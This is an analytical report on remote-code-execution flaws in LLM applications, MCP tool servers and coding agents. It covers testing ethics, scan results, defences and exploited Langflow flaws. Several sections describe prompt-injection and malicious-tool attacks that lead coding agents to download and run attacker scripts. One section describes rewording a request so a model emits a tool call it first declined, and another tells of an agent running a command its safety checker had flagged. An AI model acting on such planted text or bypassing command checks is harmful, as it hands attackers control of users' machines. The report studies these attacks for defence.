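In *Where Are the Red Lines?*, a study of how far researchers may go when scanning other people's servers, Hantke, Roth and colleagues write that testing software only on researchers' own machines also gives an incomplete picture of the web. They add that reporting a flaw to a framework's developers may not protect the websites that use it, because owners are often slow to install updates.

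Hantke and colleagues surveyed 119 people who run websites or servers, and 58% were at least somewhat comfortable with academic researchers scanning theirs. Some interviewees pointed out that criminals scan the same servers anyway and don't report what they find.

But that support falls as the test becomes more intrusive. About 70% were comfortable with a SQL injection test that only made the database pause, but only 38% with one that read the database's structure. None of the survey's scenarios involved opening a shell, so the 58% cannot justify doing so. The respondents were probably more interested in security than most owners, since they were the ones who chose to answer the team's 200,000 invitations.

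#### The case against it

A shell gives the researcher far more access than they need to check whether an attacker can run code. The researcher may see private data by accident, and the owner can't easily check what the researcher did while connected. A careful owner might have to rebuild the server and replace every key, even if the researcher did no harm. Some companies pay an outside security team for each alarm it handles, so a test can cost them money even when nothing breaks.

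The legal risk is also considerable. The German lawyers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues described large-scale testing of other people's servers as a grey area and said that only explicit permission from each owner would be legally sound. They considered changing users' data without permission plainly illegal, even if the researcher bypassed no protection. An owner could also sue for damages, and good intentions would make little difference. German law may not apply to the LLMSmith tests, but researchers often cannot tell which country a website's server is in.

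Common rules for reporting flaws are stricter than the LLMSmith procedure. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, require testers to stop as soon as they establish that a flaw exists. The templates also forbid taking any data and advise against opening command-line access. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is written for other government agencies and tells testers not to establish lasting command-line access. A US government web service uses the same wording in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*.

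These rules apply only when the organisation being tested has adopted them, and the LLMSmith study does not say whether any of the 51 applications had such a policy. Still, under the CERT/CC rule the team would have stopped after the first successful command on each application, which was enough to prove RCE on all 16. The shells showed how far an attacker could go but did not increase the count of vulnerable applications.

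For these reasons, the shells are hard to justify without the owners' permission. Hantke and colleagues point out that asking for it can be impractical in a scan of thousands of websites, and 159,009 of their invitations bounced. But 51 owners are few enough to contact individually. Some would refuse or never reply, and those who agreed might run safer applications than the rest, which would lower the measured rate. A study can report the refusals so readers can judge how large this effect might be.

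Publication in a leading journal or conference is weak evidence that a test was acceptable. Conference ethics committees usually see a study only after the researchers have finished it. At one major security conference in 2022, reviewers flagged 67 of 1,006 papers for ethical questions, and the committee recommended rejecting two. University boards can review a plan in advance, but researchers in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reported that the boards often lack the technical knowledge to assess internet measurements.

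#### A less intrusive protocol

A survey can get most of the same evidence without opening a shell:

1. Test a local copy first, if the source code is available. This shows whether the prompts work and whether they have side effects.
2. Get written permission from the application's owner, and check whether the hosting company and the model's provider also have to agree. Record every refusal.
3. Use a test account, send all requests from a fixed internet address, and give the owner a contact who can stop the test immediately.
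4. Run one command that computes the hash of a fresh random string. Do not list files or print environment variables.
5. If the application hides its output, have it send one request to the tester's machine. The request should contain only a random identifier.
6. Stop there. Do not download a script, open a shell or try to become root.
7. Ask the owner which account ran the command, whether it was in a container, which keys it could read, and whether it could change the application's files.
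8. Check that the application still works, report the result privately, and publish any accidents along with the findings.

The seventh step provides most of the information that the LLMSmith team got from its shells. Owners may answer incorrectly, but they can check their settings without exposing anyone's data. An owner who wants stronger proof can set up a copy of the server with fake keys and made-up user records, and let the testers open a shell there.

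If application owners do not answer these questions, an outside researcher would lose some detail. In the LLMSmith survey, the team got a shell on 14 (87.5%) of the 16 applications that ran commands and could reach the internet. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 98%. A researcher doing a new survey could therefore report that most such applications would probably allow a shell, but should not multiply the number found by 87.5% and present the result as a measurement.

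## Scans of tool servers and coding agents

Much of the code that acts on model output is now in coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer, and in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to offer tools to any model that connects. MCP appeared in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that by May 2026 an internet scan had counted more than 21,000 public addresses that used it.

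### From a tool call to a shell

When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts, called arguments. The application gives the model this list but not the tools' code. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each argument. The application passes these to the server, which runs the matching function.

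Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, describe a flaw in Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. In simplified form, the tool works like this:

1. Bytebot offers a tool that saves a file. One argument is the path, meaning the folder and file name.
2. A user asks the model to save some notes, and the model calls the tool with the path `notes/today.txt`.
3. The server inserts the path into a line of text and hands the line to a shell, the program that interprets operating-system commands.
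4. The shell carries out the line, and the file appears.

The shell does not distinguish the part of the line the developer wrote from the rest. Certain punctuation marks separate commands, so a "path" that contains them can carry a second command, which the shell also runs. Bytebot ran the line with administrator rights, so an attacker could gain root access, though only inside Bytebot's container.

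This is command injection. Unlike LangChain's dataframe agent, Bytebot's tool is not meant to run code, and nothing in its description suggests that it uses a shell. Other MCP tools, such as Python interpreters, do run code by design, and anyone surveying these tools has to decide whether to count them.

### What "remote" means for a tool on the user's own computer

An operator can run an MCP server as a web service. Unless the operator requires a login, anyone who finds the address can call the server's tools directly, without using a model. Remote code execution (RCE) has its usual meaning in this case.

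Padilla tested tool servers in July 2026, after gathering addresses from eleven sources and confirming 640 live servers. Test requests went to 414 of them, with no model involved. The scanner reported command injection on 38 (9.2%), but that category also includes SQL injection, so the share with command execution may be lower. The list of servers went out of date quickly, as 193 of 464 servers that responded on July 21 did not respond three days later.

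A local server is a package that users install on their own computers. The application starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly, so outsiders cannot connect to it over the network. The server runs under the user's account and can usually read the user's files.

An attacker can still act remotely, but must get the model to read their text, which might be in a web page, a project file or the output of another tool. The model must then make the harmful call. The victim is the user, not a company that runs a website. The document attack on LoLLMs described earlier also reached the victim's own computer.

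It therefore matters who supplies the text in a test. A stranger who types an attack into a public chat box may gain access to someone else's server, but users who type one on their own computers gain nothing, because they can already run commands there. A test that presents the attack as the user's own request does not show that the model would follow the same text in a web page. In the TicketOracle experiments, for example, DeepSeek R1 followed most of the attacks in the chat box but none of those in the concert review.

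### VIPER-MCP's scan of 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories by searching GitHub for MCP keywords and topic tags. They removed client programs, developer kits, documentation and forks (copies of other projects), and kept only servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Their tool, VIPER-MCP, confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in the remaining 39,884 repositories.

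VIPER-MCP first uses CodeQL to search the source code, without running it, for paths from each tool's arguments to functions that run shell commands, contact web addresses or open files. It discards paths on which the code makes the argument safe, then matches each remaining path to its tool.

VIPER-MCP then starts the server and connects a real model (GPT-5.4 in the large scan). A language model writes four versions of a request meant to make the connected model call the vulnerable tool with a harmful value. VIPER-MCP records what reaches the dangerous functions and then, like AgentFuzz, revises either the wording of the request or the value in it.

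Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the model called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the dangerous function, and the run had a visible effect. A language model judged from the recorded evidence whether these conditions were met. This standard is stricter than ChainFuzzer's for command injection.

The connected model often prevented an attack by making the harmful value harmless before sending it. This happened repeatedly in context-sync, a server with a tool for the version-control program Git. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce a visible effect there, so a test with one attempt would probably have missed the flaw.

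#### How many of the flaws run commands

The 106 flaws had received 67 CVE identifiers when the study appeared. The published list has 66 entries, of which 34 (52%) are command injection. The others let an attacker reach files or web addresses that should be off limits. If all 106 flaws have the same mix, about 55 are command injection, or one for every 725 repositories scanned.

The true number is probably higher. VIPER-MCP can confirm a flaw only if the server starts, and some servers need outside services that were not available. Sun and colleagues do not report how many servers started or how many the first search flagged. VIPER-MCP also does not look for code injection, so it would miss a tool that passes an argument to Python's `eval`. The team excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands.

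Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws, and it triggered a flaw in 120 (92%). But VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If it found all 67 again, it found 53 of the other 63 (84%), which is a fairer estimate of its recall. It reported no flaws in 130 servers that two experts had judged safe.

The result depends on which model writes the attacks. In a separate comparison on the same 130 vulnerable servers, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 83 to 88 when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the attacks, depending on which model was connected to the server. It succeeded on two at most with Claude Haiku 4.5, because Claude refused to write them. A survey may therefore find few flaws because the model it used refused to look for them.

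### ToFu's 253 flaws

The figure of 253 verified flaws affecting 343 tools in 118 servers comes from Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*. They started from MCPCorpus, an existing dataset of MCP projects, and lost most of it before testing began:

| Step | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Records in MCPCorpus | 13,875 |
| At least ten stars, without archived projects, clients or duplicates | 2,222 |
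| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one tool found in the code | 1,404 |
| Server installs and lists its tools | 482 |
| Server runs at least one tool call | 417 |
| At least one call succeeds | 273 |
| ToFu reports a possible flaw | 147 |
| People confirm a flaw | 118 |

Many servers dropped out because they failed to install, crashed or needed a password for another service. Even among the final 273, ToFu could often test only part of a server. It ran all 123 tools of one server for the Sitecore publishing system, but all but one failed at login.

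ToFu is a fuzzer that calls each tool directly with harmful values, so no model chose or called the tools during these tests. In the main run, it tested each tool for 60 seconds. Before the fuzzing starts, GPT-4.1 reads the tool's description, selects suitable checks from a set of 74 and writes the first inputs. The checks then determine whether the tool did something its description rules out. For example, a tool that takes screenshots of web pages should not open a private file on the server's disk, but ToFu found one that returned a picture of the file.

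ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. Ananto and colleagues reproduced them, read the code and rejected 103, partly to avoid counting it as a flaw when a tool designed to run scripts runs one. They merged another 152 as duplicates, which left 253.

To justify leaving out the model, Ananto and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to repeat text formatted as a tool call. It declined at first but produced the call when they reworded the request, and the framework ran it. They reproduced this behaviour in six frameworks. The experiment is a good reason for developers not to trust tool arguments just because a model wrote them, but it does not show that a stronger model would pass on the inputs behind all 253 flaws.

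#### Three cases of command injection

Most of the flaws in the ToFu study do not let an attacker run code:

| Type of flaw | What the attacker can do | VIPER-MCP's CVE list | ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Run operating-system commands | 34 | 3 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 23 | 64 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact a chosen address | 8 | 7 |
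| Both path traversal and request forgery | Either of the above | 1 | 0 |
| Reflected output | Have text returned unchanged, which a browser might run as a script | Not tested | 115 |
| Log injection | Add false entries to a log | Not tested | 58 |
| Other | Mostly leak data | Not tested | 6 |
| Total | | 66 | 253 |

Command injection accounts for 3 of the 253 flaws and affects at most 3 of the 273 servers (1.1%). Quoting 118 of 273 (43%) as the share with remote code execution flaws overstates the study's result about fortyfold.

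However, three is probably too low. ToFu can monitor which commands a server runs only if the server is written in Python. For JavaScript servers, it mainly checks whether a tool accepts a suspicious value, and it looks for shell punctuation only in arguments whose names suggest a command. ToFu would probably not classify the flaw in Bytebot's file tool as command injection, because the tool is written in TypeScript, which runs as JavaScript, and the dangerous argument is a path. Of the 34 command injections on VIPER-MCP's list, 27 are in TypeScript or JavaScript servers.

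#### Running VIPER-MCP on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers. Its code search flagged 48 (18%), and its model-driven tests confirmed one exploit in each of 11 servers. Four of the 11 exploits were in tools built to run code, such as a Python interpreter, although Sun and colleagues had said they would not count such cases. VIPER-MCP's automatic judge evidently does not always apply that rule, so a person still needs to check its results.

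Without those four, VIPER-MCP confirmed flaws of all three types in 7 of 273 servers (2.6%). Its original scan confirmed 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories (0.27%). The main reason for the tenfold difference is probably that all 273 servers could run at least one tool, while many of the 39,884 repositories may not have produced a working server. The 273 servers also had at least ten stars each, and the two scans used different settings.

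Similar scans are worth repeating, because three identical ToFu runs each reported between 427 and 436 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. The tests also need a sandbox, because during fuzzing one server deleted files outside its own folder and another started programs without limit.

### Warnings in tool descriptions as a defence

A model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments partly by reading the tool's description, so a warning there might stop the model from passing on an attack. In July 2026, Shi, Fu and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They first read the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found security restrictions in only 7%.

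They also collected 53 known flaws in 45 servers. Of these flaws, 27 were command injection and two were code injection, so 55% could let an attacker run code or commands.

SpellSmith is a defence that rewrites a tool's description without changing its code. The new description states what sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments might contain an attacker's text, and what the model should refuse. SpellSmith can also make the model review each planned call before the application sends it.

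Shi and colleagues tested SpellSmith with 792 attack prompts based on the known flaws, using GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

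The review alone worked better than the best description alone. A warning about the wrong type of flaw worked almost as well as SpellSmith's, which suggests that GPT-4o responded mostly to the detailed call for caution rather than to the facts about the flaw.

These reductions are large, but the percentages combine all types of flaw, so they do not show the effect on command injection alone. Shi and colleagues also do not report how often SpellSmith blocked legitimate requests, and a model that refused every call would score a perfect 0%. The results apply to one model, and a warning in the prompt may work less well on another, as Llama's results in the TicketOracle experiments suggest.

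SpellSmith also leaves the vulnerable code in place, so an outsider who sends requests straight to a web-hosted server can ignore the description. It is more useful for a local server, where the attacker has to go through the model.

### Surveys of coding agents

A coding agent usually has a tool for running commands, because programmers need to install packages and test their work. An attacker therefore only has to get the model to run a malicious command, without needing a flaw like Bytebot's. Surveys of these agents count successful attempts, and each result applies to the particular combination of agent, model and attack tested.

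*AIShellJack* is a system for testing whether text planted in a coding project can take over an AI coding assistant. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests of 314 attack texts on Cursor and GitHub Copilot in five real projects. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The original paper, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), reports that Cursor executed commands in 75% to 88% of tests, depending on the type of project. The tests used models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. Two products are also too few to show what share of coding agents is vulnerable.

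*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers six agents: Claude Code, Cline, Copilot, Cursor, Trae and Windsurf. In the attack, the user has connected a malicious tool and makes a harmless request for a maze game. The tool's description leads the model to call it, and the tool then returns instructions to download and run a script. An attempt counts as a success if the agent calls its command tool with the attacker's command.

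The attack worked at least some of the time on all six agents in their older versions, with every model tested. A revised version of the study adds newer agents and models from 2026, with up to ten attempts per combination:

| Newer agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0% | 0% | Not available | Not available |
| Cursor | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
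| Windsurf | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Cline | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Trae | Not available | Not available | 100% | 0% |

Copilot is missing because the researchers could not buy a new subscription.

Changes to the agents explain part of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 70% of attempts on the older version of Claude Code and in none on the newer version. On Cursor, with the same model, the rate fell from 100% to 20%. Xie and colleagues credit a design change in both agents, which now show the model only the names of tools at first and so keep the malicious description away from it.

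The model also matters for agents without this design. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the newer versions of Cline and Windsurf ran the attacker's command every time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, a difference too large to be chance. These results contradict their claim that such agents remain exposed whichever model they use.

The attack also requires the user to connect the malicious tool. If the tool runs as a local server, the user has already run the attacker's program by installing it, so the attacker has little need to trick the model. The results are more relevant to tools that run on the attacker's own server, which could not otherwise run commands on the user's computer.

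Some agents check commands before running them, but the check may fail. In one test on the older Claude Code, a second model marked the attacker's command as unsafe, and the main model ran it anyway. Adversa AI, a security company, found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 of 11 popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Only the agent Continue blocked every technique the company tried.

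## Repairs, exposed servers and real attacks

A flaw matters for as long as it stays unfixed on a server that attackers can reach, and survey percentages don't measure how long that is. Shen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what happens after someone reports a flaw. They sorted the 221 recorded flaws in 50 popular agent applications by type and cause, then checked what the developers had done about each one.

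| Type of flaw | Flaws | Mean CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 48 | 9.24 |
| Path traversal | 39 | 8.15 |
| Faulty login or permission checks | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | 7.41 |
| Cross-site scripting (a script runs in a user's browser) | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | 16 | 6.52 |
| SQL injection | 15 | 8.70 |
| Command injection | 7 | 8.32 |
| Six other types | 21 | 3.10 to 7.90 |

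Code injection was the most common and most severe type of flaw. Together with command injection, it accounts for 55 of the 221 flaws (25%). The number that let an attacker run code may be higher, because the labels describe where an attack starts. In one LlamaIndex flaw, for example, the framework copied a user's question into a database command. That is SQL injection, but the database could load an add-on that runs operating-system commands, so an attacker could then take over the host.

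The most common cause, behind 52 flaws, was that an application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it properly. Not all 52 are RCE flaws, since the tool might query a database or fetch a web page. The study counts types of flaw and their causes separately, so its totals don't show how many of the 55 code and command flaws can be exploited through a model.

Attackers needed the model, its prompts or its stored documents to exploit 82 of the 221 flaws (37%). The other 139 were mistakes that any web application can have.

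### How many flaws stayed open

| What happened | Flaws | Share of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | 104 | 47.1% |
| The repair works only if the user configures it correctly | 12 | 5.4% |
| The repair failed | 43 | 19.5% |
| Developers replied but changed nothing | 10 | 4.5% |
| Developers ignored or disputed the report | 52 | 23.5% |

The last two rows add up to the 28.1% of flaws that developers had not mitigated. Some of the disputed reports may have been wrong, so the share of real flaws left open may be a little lower.

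Shen and colleagues report that 116 of 159 attempted repairs (73.0%) were effective. These include 12 repairs that depend on the user's configuration. If those 12 are not counted as effective, the success rate is 65.4%.

Developers who made a repair took a median of 11 days and a mean of 30.3, and the slowest repair took 209 days. These times leave out the 62 flaws that nobody repaired. With those included, the median time to a repair is between 11 and 50 days. The times include the 43 repairs that failed, so the median time to a repair that works must be longer still.

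### Why the repairs failed

Seventeen of the 43 failed repairs consisted only of a warning or a move to an experimental package, neither of which changes what the code does. Another 24 were filters that attackers could get around. Filtering was by far the most common repair, used for 93 flaws, because developers can add a few checks without redesigning anything. Developers moved the risky code into an isolated environment for only two flaws.

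Repairs failed much more often when the flaw involved model output passed to a tool. The collection had only 52 such flaws, but they account for 24 of the 43 failed repairs. Their failure rate was at least 46%, since developers may not have tried to repair all 52. For all other flaws, the rate was at most 18%.

LangChain's developers had difficulty securing `PALChain`, a function that solves reasoning and arithmetic problems by having a model write Python. At first it ran whatever the model wrote. After researchers reported the flaw, the developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers soon found a function missing from the list. The developers added it, and researchers then used Python's ability to inspect its own objects to reach the same commands. The developers blocked that too, but one of them concluded that no list of forbidden operations could guarantee safety, and renamed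 the change to avoid promising a fix. The team eventually moved `PALChain` to its experimental package.

A list of permitted operations is safer in principle, but it restricts what the model can do. That may be acceptable for arithmetic, although Reiner got past the restriction in LoLLMs's calculator, which allowed only mathematical functions. For an agent that has to analyse any spreadsheet a user uploads, a short list would remove much of the reason for using a model.

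### Is running code a feature?

Some developers deliberately left flaws open. Shen and colleagues collected their explanations, which were essentially that running code is the product's purpose and that whoever deploys it must do so safely.

A Langflow developer declined to secure a component that runs Python because, even with a sandbox, "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer thought administrators should not let clients run code. LlamaIndex's developers said much the same about a tool that turns questions into database commands, and noted that their security policy generally excludes such flaws from rewards and CVE entries. The developers of MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, worried that securing it would remove functions. For example, an agent that writes a disk-cleaning program has to delete files to test it.

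Much of this argument is true. A library's developer cannot know whether someone will use it on a laptop or behind a public chat box, and only the deployer controls the network and the logins. LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` setting fits this argument well, because the function it controls will not start until the deployer accepts the risk.

The argument is much weaker as a description of what deployers do. In the LLMSmith survey, only two of the 51 applications protected their server from the model's code, and all 16 with RCE could contact any machine on the internet. Those applications date from 2023, before LangChain's setting existed, so deployers today may do better.

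Sometimes the deployer has no choice. Langflow's spreadsheet block automatically opted users in to LangChain's risk, and they could not opt out. Another Langflow flaw, described below, let strangers run code without an account, so an administrator who followed the developer's advice and denied every client permission to run code would still have been exposed.

The point about sandboxes is also weaker than it seems, because an attacker who has to escape a container needs a second flaw. MetaGPT could test its disk-cleaning program in a container full of disposable files. Shen and colleagues do point out two real limits. A service with millions of users may be unable to start a container for each session, and an agent that has to change the user's real system cannot work in isolation. Neither limit applies to most tools that answer questions about a table.

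A survey that leaves out disputed cases, which the developers don't consider flaws, will report fewer flaws in the same software than one that includes them, so it should list those cases separately.

### What happened to LLMSmith's reports

The LLMSmith team reported its findings to framework and application developers. Developers of eight of the 11 frameworks replied within about two days, but their repairs often took a long time.

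Application developers responded less consistently. Seven reports had received no answer when the study appeared. The developers who replied took two to three days on average, and some added protection within two hours. LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting service Streamlit later warned users about functions that run code.

The team does not say how many of the 17 exploited applications their owners repaired, so the 33% rate applies only to the time of testing.

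### Recorded flaws depend on who is looking

Shen and colleagues could study only flaws that somebody had looked for, found and reported. In 2026 the amount of looking changed dramatically.

The Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) describes how the vulnerability reports that open-source projects receive from people using language models have improved. In 2025, such a report was likely to be worthless. By July 2026, it probably described a real bug, though it still often misjudged how serious the bug was or whether anyone could exploit it.

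Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. This rise is far more likely to come from flaws becoming easier to find than from the world's software becoming twice as faulty in six months, though there may also be more code to search.

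The same research counted more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for coordinating agents. Those 782 are more than three times the 221 that Shen and colleagues found in their 50 applications across all earlier years. The two counts cover different software, so the ratio isn't a growth rate, but anyone who repeated Shen's study now would almost certainly find more flaws.

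The types of flaw found also depend on how researchers search. Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to have been discovered by AI led to RCE, compared with 26% of other CVEs. AI tools may be better at finding this kind of flaw, or researchers may be using them on software where it is common. Google favours the second kind of explanation for the higher risk ratings of AI-discovered flaws, saying that researchers tend to aim their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly.

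A long list of recent CVEs can therefore be a good sign. The Internet Security Research Group guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026, while the vast majority of projects that don't run such audits will remain extremely vulnerable. The audited projects would then have more published CVEs but safer software. To compare projects fairly, a researcher has to search all of them with the same tool and budget, as the AgentFuzz team did.

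### Flawed components inside an agent

An agent also contains other people's code, which has recorded flaws of its own. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) examines what such flaws do when an agent runs. The researchers had no record of what real users ask agents to do, so they chose tasks and inputs that met the conditions for each flaw. The study therefore doesn't show how often a flawed component can be triggered, as the researchers acknowledge.

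The OSCAR tool runs the same task twice, once with the flawed version of a component and once with the repaired version. If the agent does something harmful only with the flawed version, and the repair was meant to prevent that action, OSCAR attributes the harm to the flaw.

The team applied this to five agent programs that work with ARIS, an open-source system for automated research:

| Step | Result |
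|---|---|
| Components listed by the five programs | 5,941 |
| Versions of components with a known flaw | 117 |
| Different CVEs in those versions | 303 |
| Flaws reachable through the agents' normal functions | 25 |
| Flaws that caused a harmful effect in the test | 9 |

The team triggered the flaw in 9 of the 25 reachable cases, but this does not mean that 36% of reachable flaws can be triggered. In one of the nine cases, the team asked an agent to save a screenshot to a path outside the permitted folder. The flawed component saved the file there, and the repaired one did not. The test shows that the flaw works in this agent, but not how often an outsider would control that path. The nine cases also involve only five different CVEs, because the team counted the same flaw again in each program that contained it.

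None of the nine involved running an attacker's code. Four of them changed files or saved files in the wrong place, and most of the others exposed credentials or data that the agent should not have had.

The study is more useful as a warning about dependency scanners, which compare a program's components with a list of known flaws. Their totals can be several times the number of ways into an agent. The scan produced 303 CVEs, but only 25 flaws could be reached in normal use. In a separate test of 50 cases, the agent could reach the flawed code in 44, but the flaw had a harmful effect in only 28.

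### What internet-wide scans count

An internet-wide scan measures exposure by sending a short request to a very large number of addresses and trying to identify the software from each reply. It can show how many servers are reachable, how many respond without requiring a login, and which version they run if the reply includes it.

The best recent figures come from a scan by Mysterium VPN, which Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. The company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026, and only 2% of them, or about 735, required HTTP authentication. Mysterium sells privacy software, so it has an interest in alarming results, but other researchers could check the count by repeating the scan.

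The other 36,000 endpoints are not necessarily open to everyone. An HTTP gate is a login that the web server requires before it sends anything. An application can instead show its own login page, which a simple scan may record as having no gate. An AI endpoint may also only return a model's text. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers would run a stranger's code.

Version numbers help a scan estimate how many servers are vulnerable, because a server that reports a version older than the repair probably still has the flaw. But the owner may have blocked the vulnerable endpoint or applied the repair without changing the version number. Some of the servers may also be decoys that security companies put online to attract attackers. A scan also misses vulnerable internal assistants behind company firewalls.

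A scanner can only find out whether a server runs an attacker's code by trying an attack. Padilla did this to 414 servers in a scan of MCP servers, which raises the questions about permission discussed earlier. Most scans don't try an attack, so they don't justify a headline that calls every exposed server "vulnerable".

### The attacks on Langflow

The clearest evidence of real attacks on LLM applications concerns Langflow, and much of it involves a single endpoint that checks whether Python code is valid.

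The endpoint checked function definitions by passing the code to Python's `exec`. Python runs some parts of a function as soon as it reads the definition, so an attacker could put a command in one of those parts and the endpoint would run it during the check.

The LLMSmith team reported this Langflow endpoint in 2023. Miggo's *CVE-2024-48061* records a similar problem with it in versions up to 1.0.18. Sunkavally (2025) then described it again as CVE-2025-3248 in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and noted that an attacker needed no account. BeyondMachines estimates that the flaw had been in the code for about two years (*Critical vulnerability reported in Langflow AI builder enabling unauthenticated remote code execution*). According to Horizon3.ai's advisory *H3-2025-0025*, an attacker could take over the server and reach any data source connected to it.

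Langflow's developers repaired the flaw in version 1.3.0, and Sunkavally published the details on April 9, 2025. Recorded Future's *Langflow* reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 5. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) includes CISA's assessment that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control.

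The endpoint still had flaws after the repair. OSV's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) describes another way to run code through it without a login, and Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on September 1 that attackers were using this method. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* covers another flaw in the endpoint, CVE-2026-0770. Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, reports that this flaw affects versions up to 1.7.3 and is also in CISA's catalogue.

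One endpoint thus has five CVE numbers from four years. Counting CVEs would give five flaws, though all five might come from one faulty design decision.

Attackers have used other routes into Langflow. Vaghela's *Langflow AI Code Injection to RCE Flaw* describes CVE-2026-33017, in which the attacker's code arrives in structured data that the user sends to the server. CVE-2026-33497 lets a stranger read files, including the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attempts to do this from 275 internet addresses between August 19 and 31, 2026. Owners have to replace the key after they upgrade, because an attacker who has already copied it could keep using it.

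By August 27, CISA's catalogue contained six other Langflow flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts in October.

#### How long an old flaw stays useful

Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 in November 2026, some 19 months after the repair. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collects social media posts about the flaw, including posts from that month saying that someone used it to attack a decoy server run by the security company VulnCheck and looked for keys to AI providers. The attack came from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign by AI agents. A decoy has no real victim, but attackers would have little reason to keep trying the flaw if no real servers still had it.

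The time between a repair and the first attack is also getting shorter. Mascellino reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month across all software in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Google thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI tools help attackers work out a flaw from its repair. Riley (2026) reported in November, in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, that Google had seen AI do this without human help. An owner who takes a month to install an update now runs a greater risk than the developers' median repair time of 11 days suggests.

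### Did the code pass through a model?

| Flaw | What the attacker sends | Through a model? | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code, to the validation endpoint | No | In CISA's catalogue since May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Code, to the same endpoint | No | Attacks reported by September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Code, to the same endpoint | No | In CISA's catalogue |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code, in structured data | No | In CISA's catalogue |
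| CVE-2026-33497 | A request for a file | No | 275 addresses in August 2026 |

In every mass attack in this record, the attackers sent their code or requests straight to the server, not through a model. They could have done the same if Langflow had nothing to do with AI. The AI agents in the November campaign may have carried out the attack, but the victim's own model played no part in it.

The same is true of an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* covers a May 2026 report in which Google described attacks on the supply chain of AI software, including the one on LiteLLM. In a supply-chain attack, the harmful code arrives with the software itself.

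Langflow does have flaws that work through a model. Its built-in assistant uses a model to write new components, then checks them. Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* explains that the check runs the model's code when it creates the component. GCVE's advisory *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* gives the same call chain. This is the same mistake as in the validation endpoint, but here the attacker needs an account and has to get a model to write the code.

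Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that IBM, which makes Langflow, disclosed four more flaws on October 28. One lets a user with few privileges get the assistant to write and submit code that contains operating-system commands. That flaw has a severity score of 8.8, while two others that attackers can exploit without an account score 9.8. All four affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. There is no documented mass attack through the assistant.

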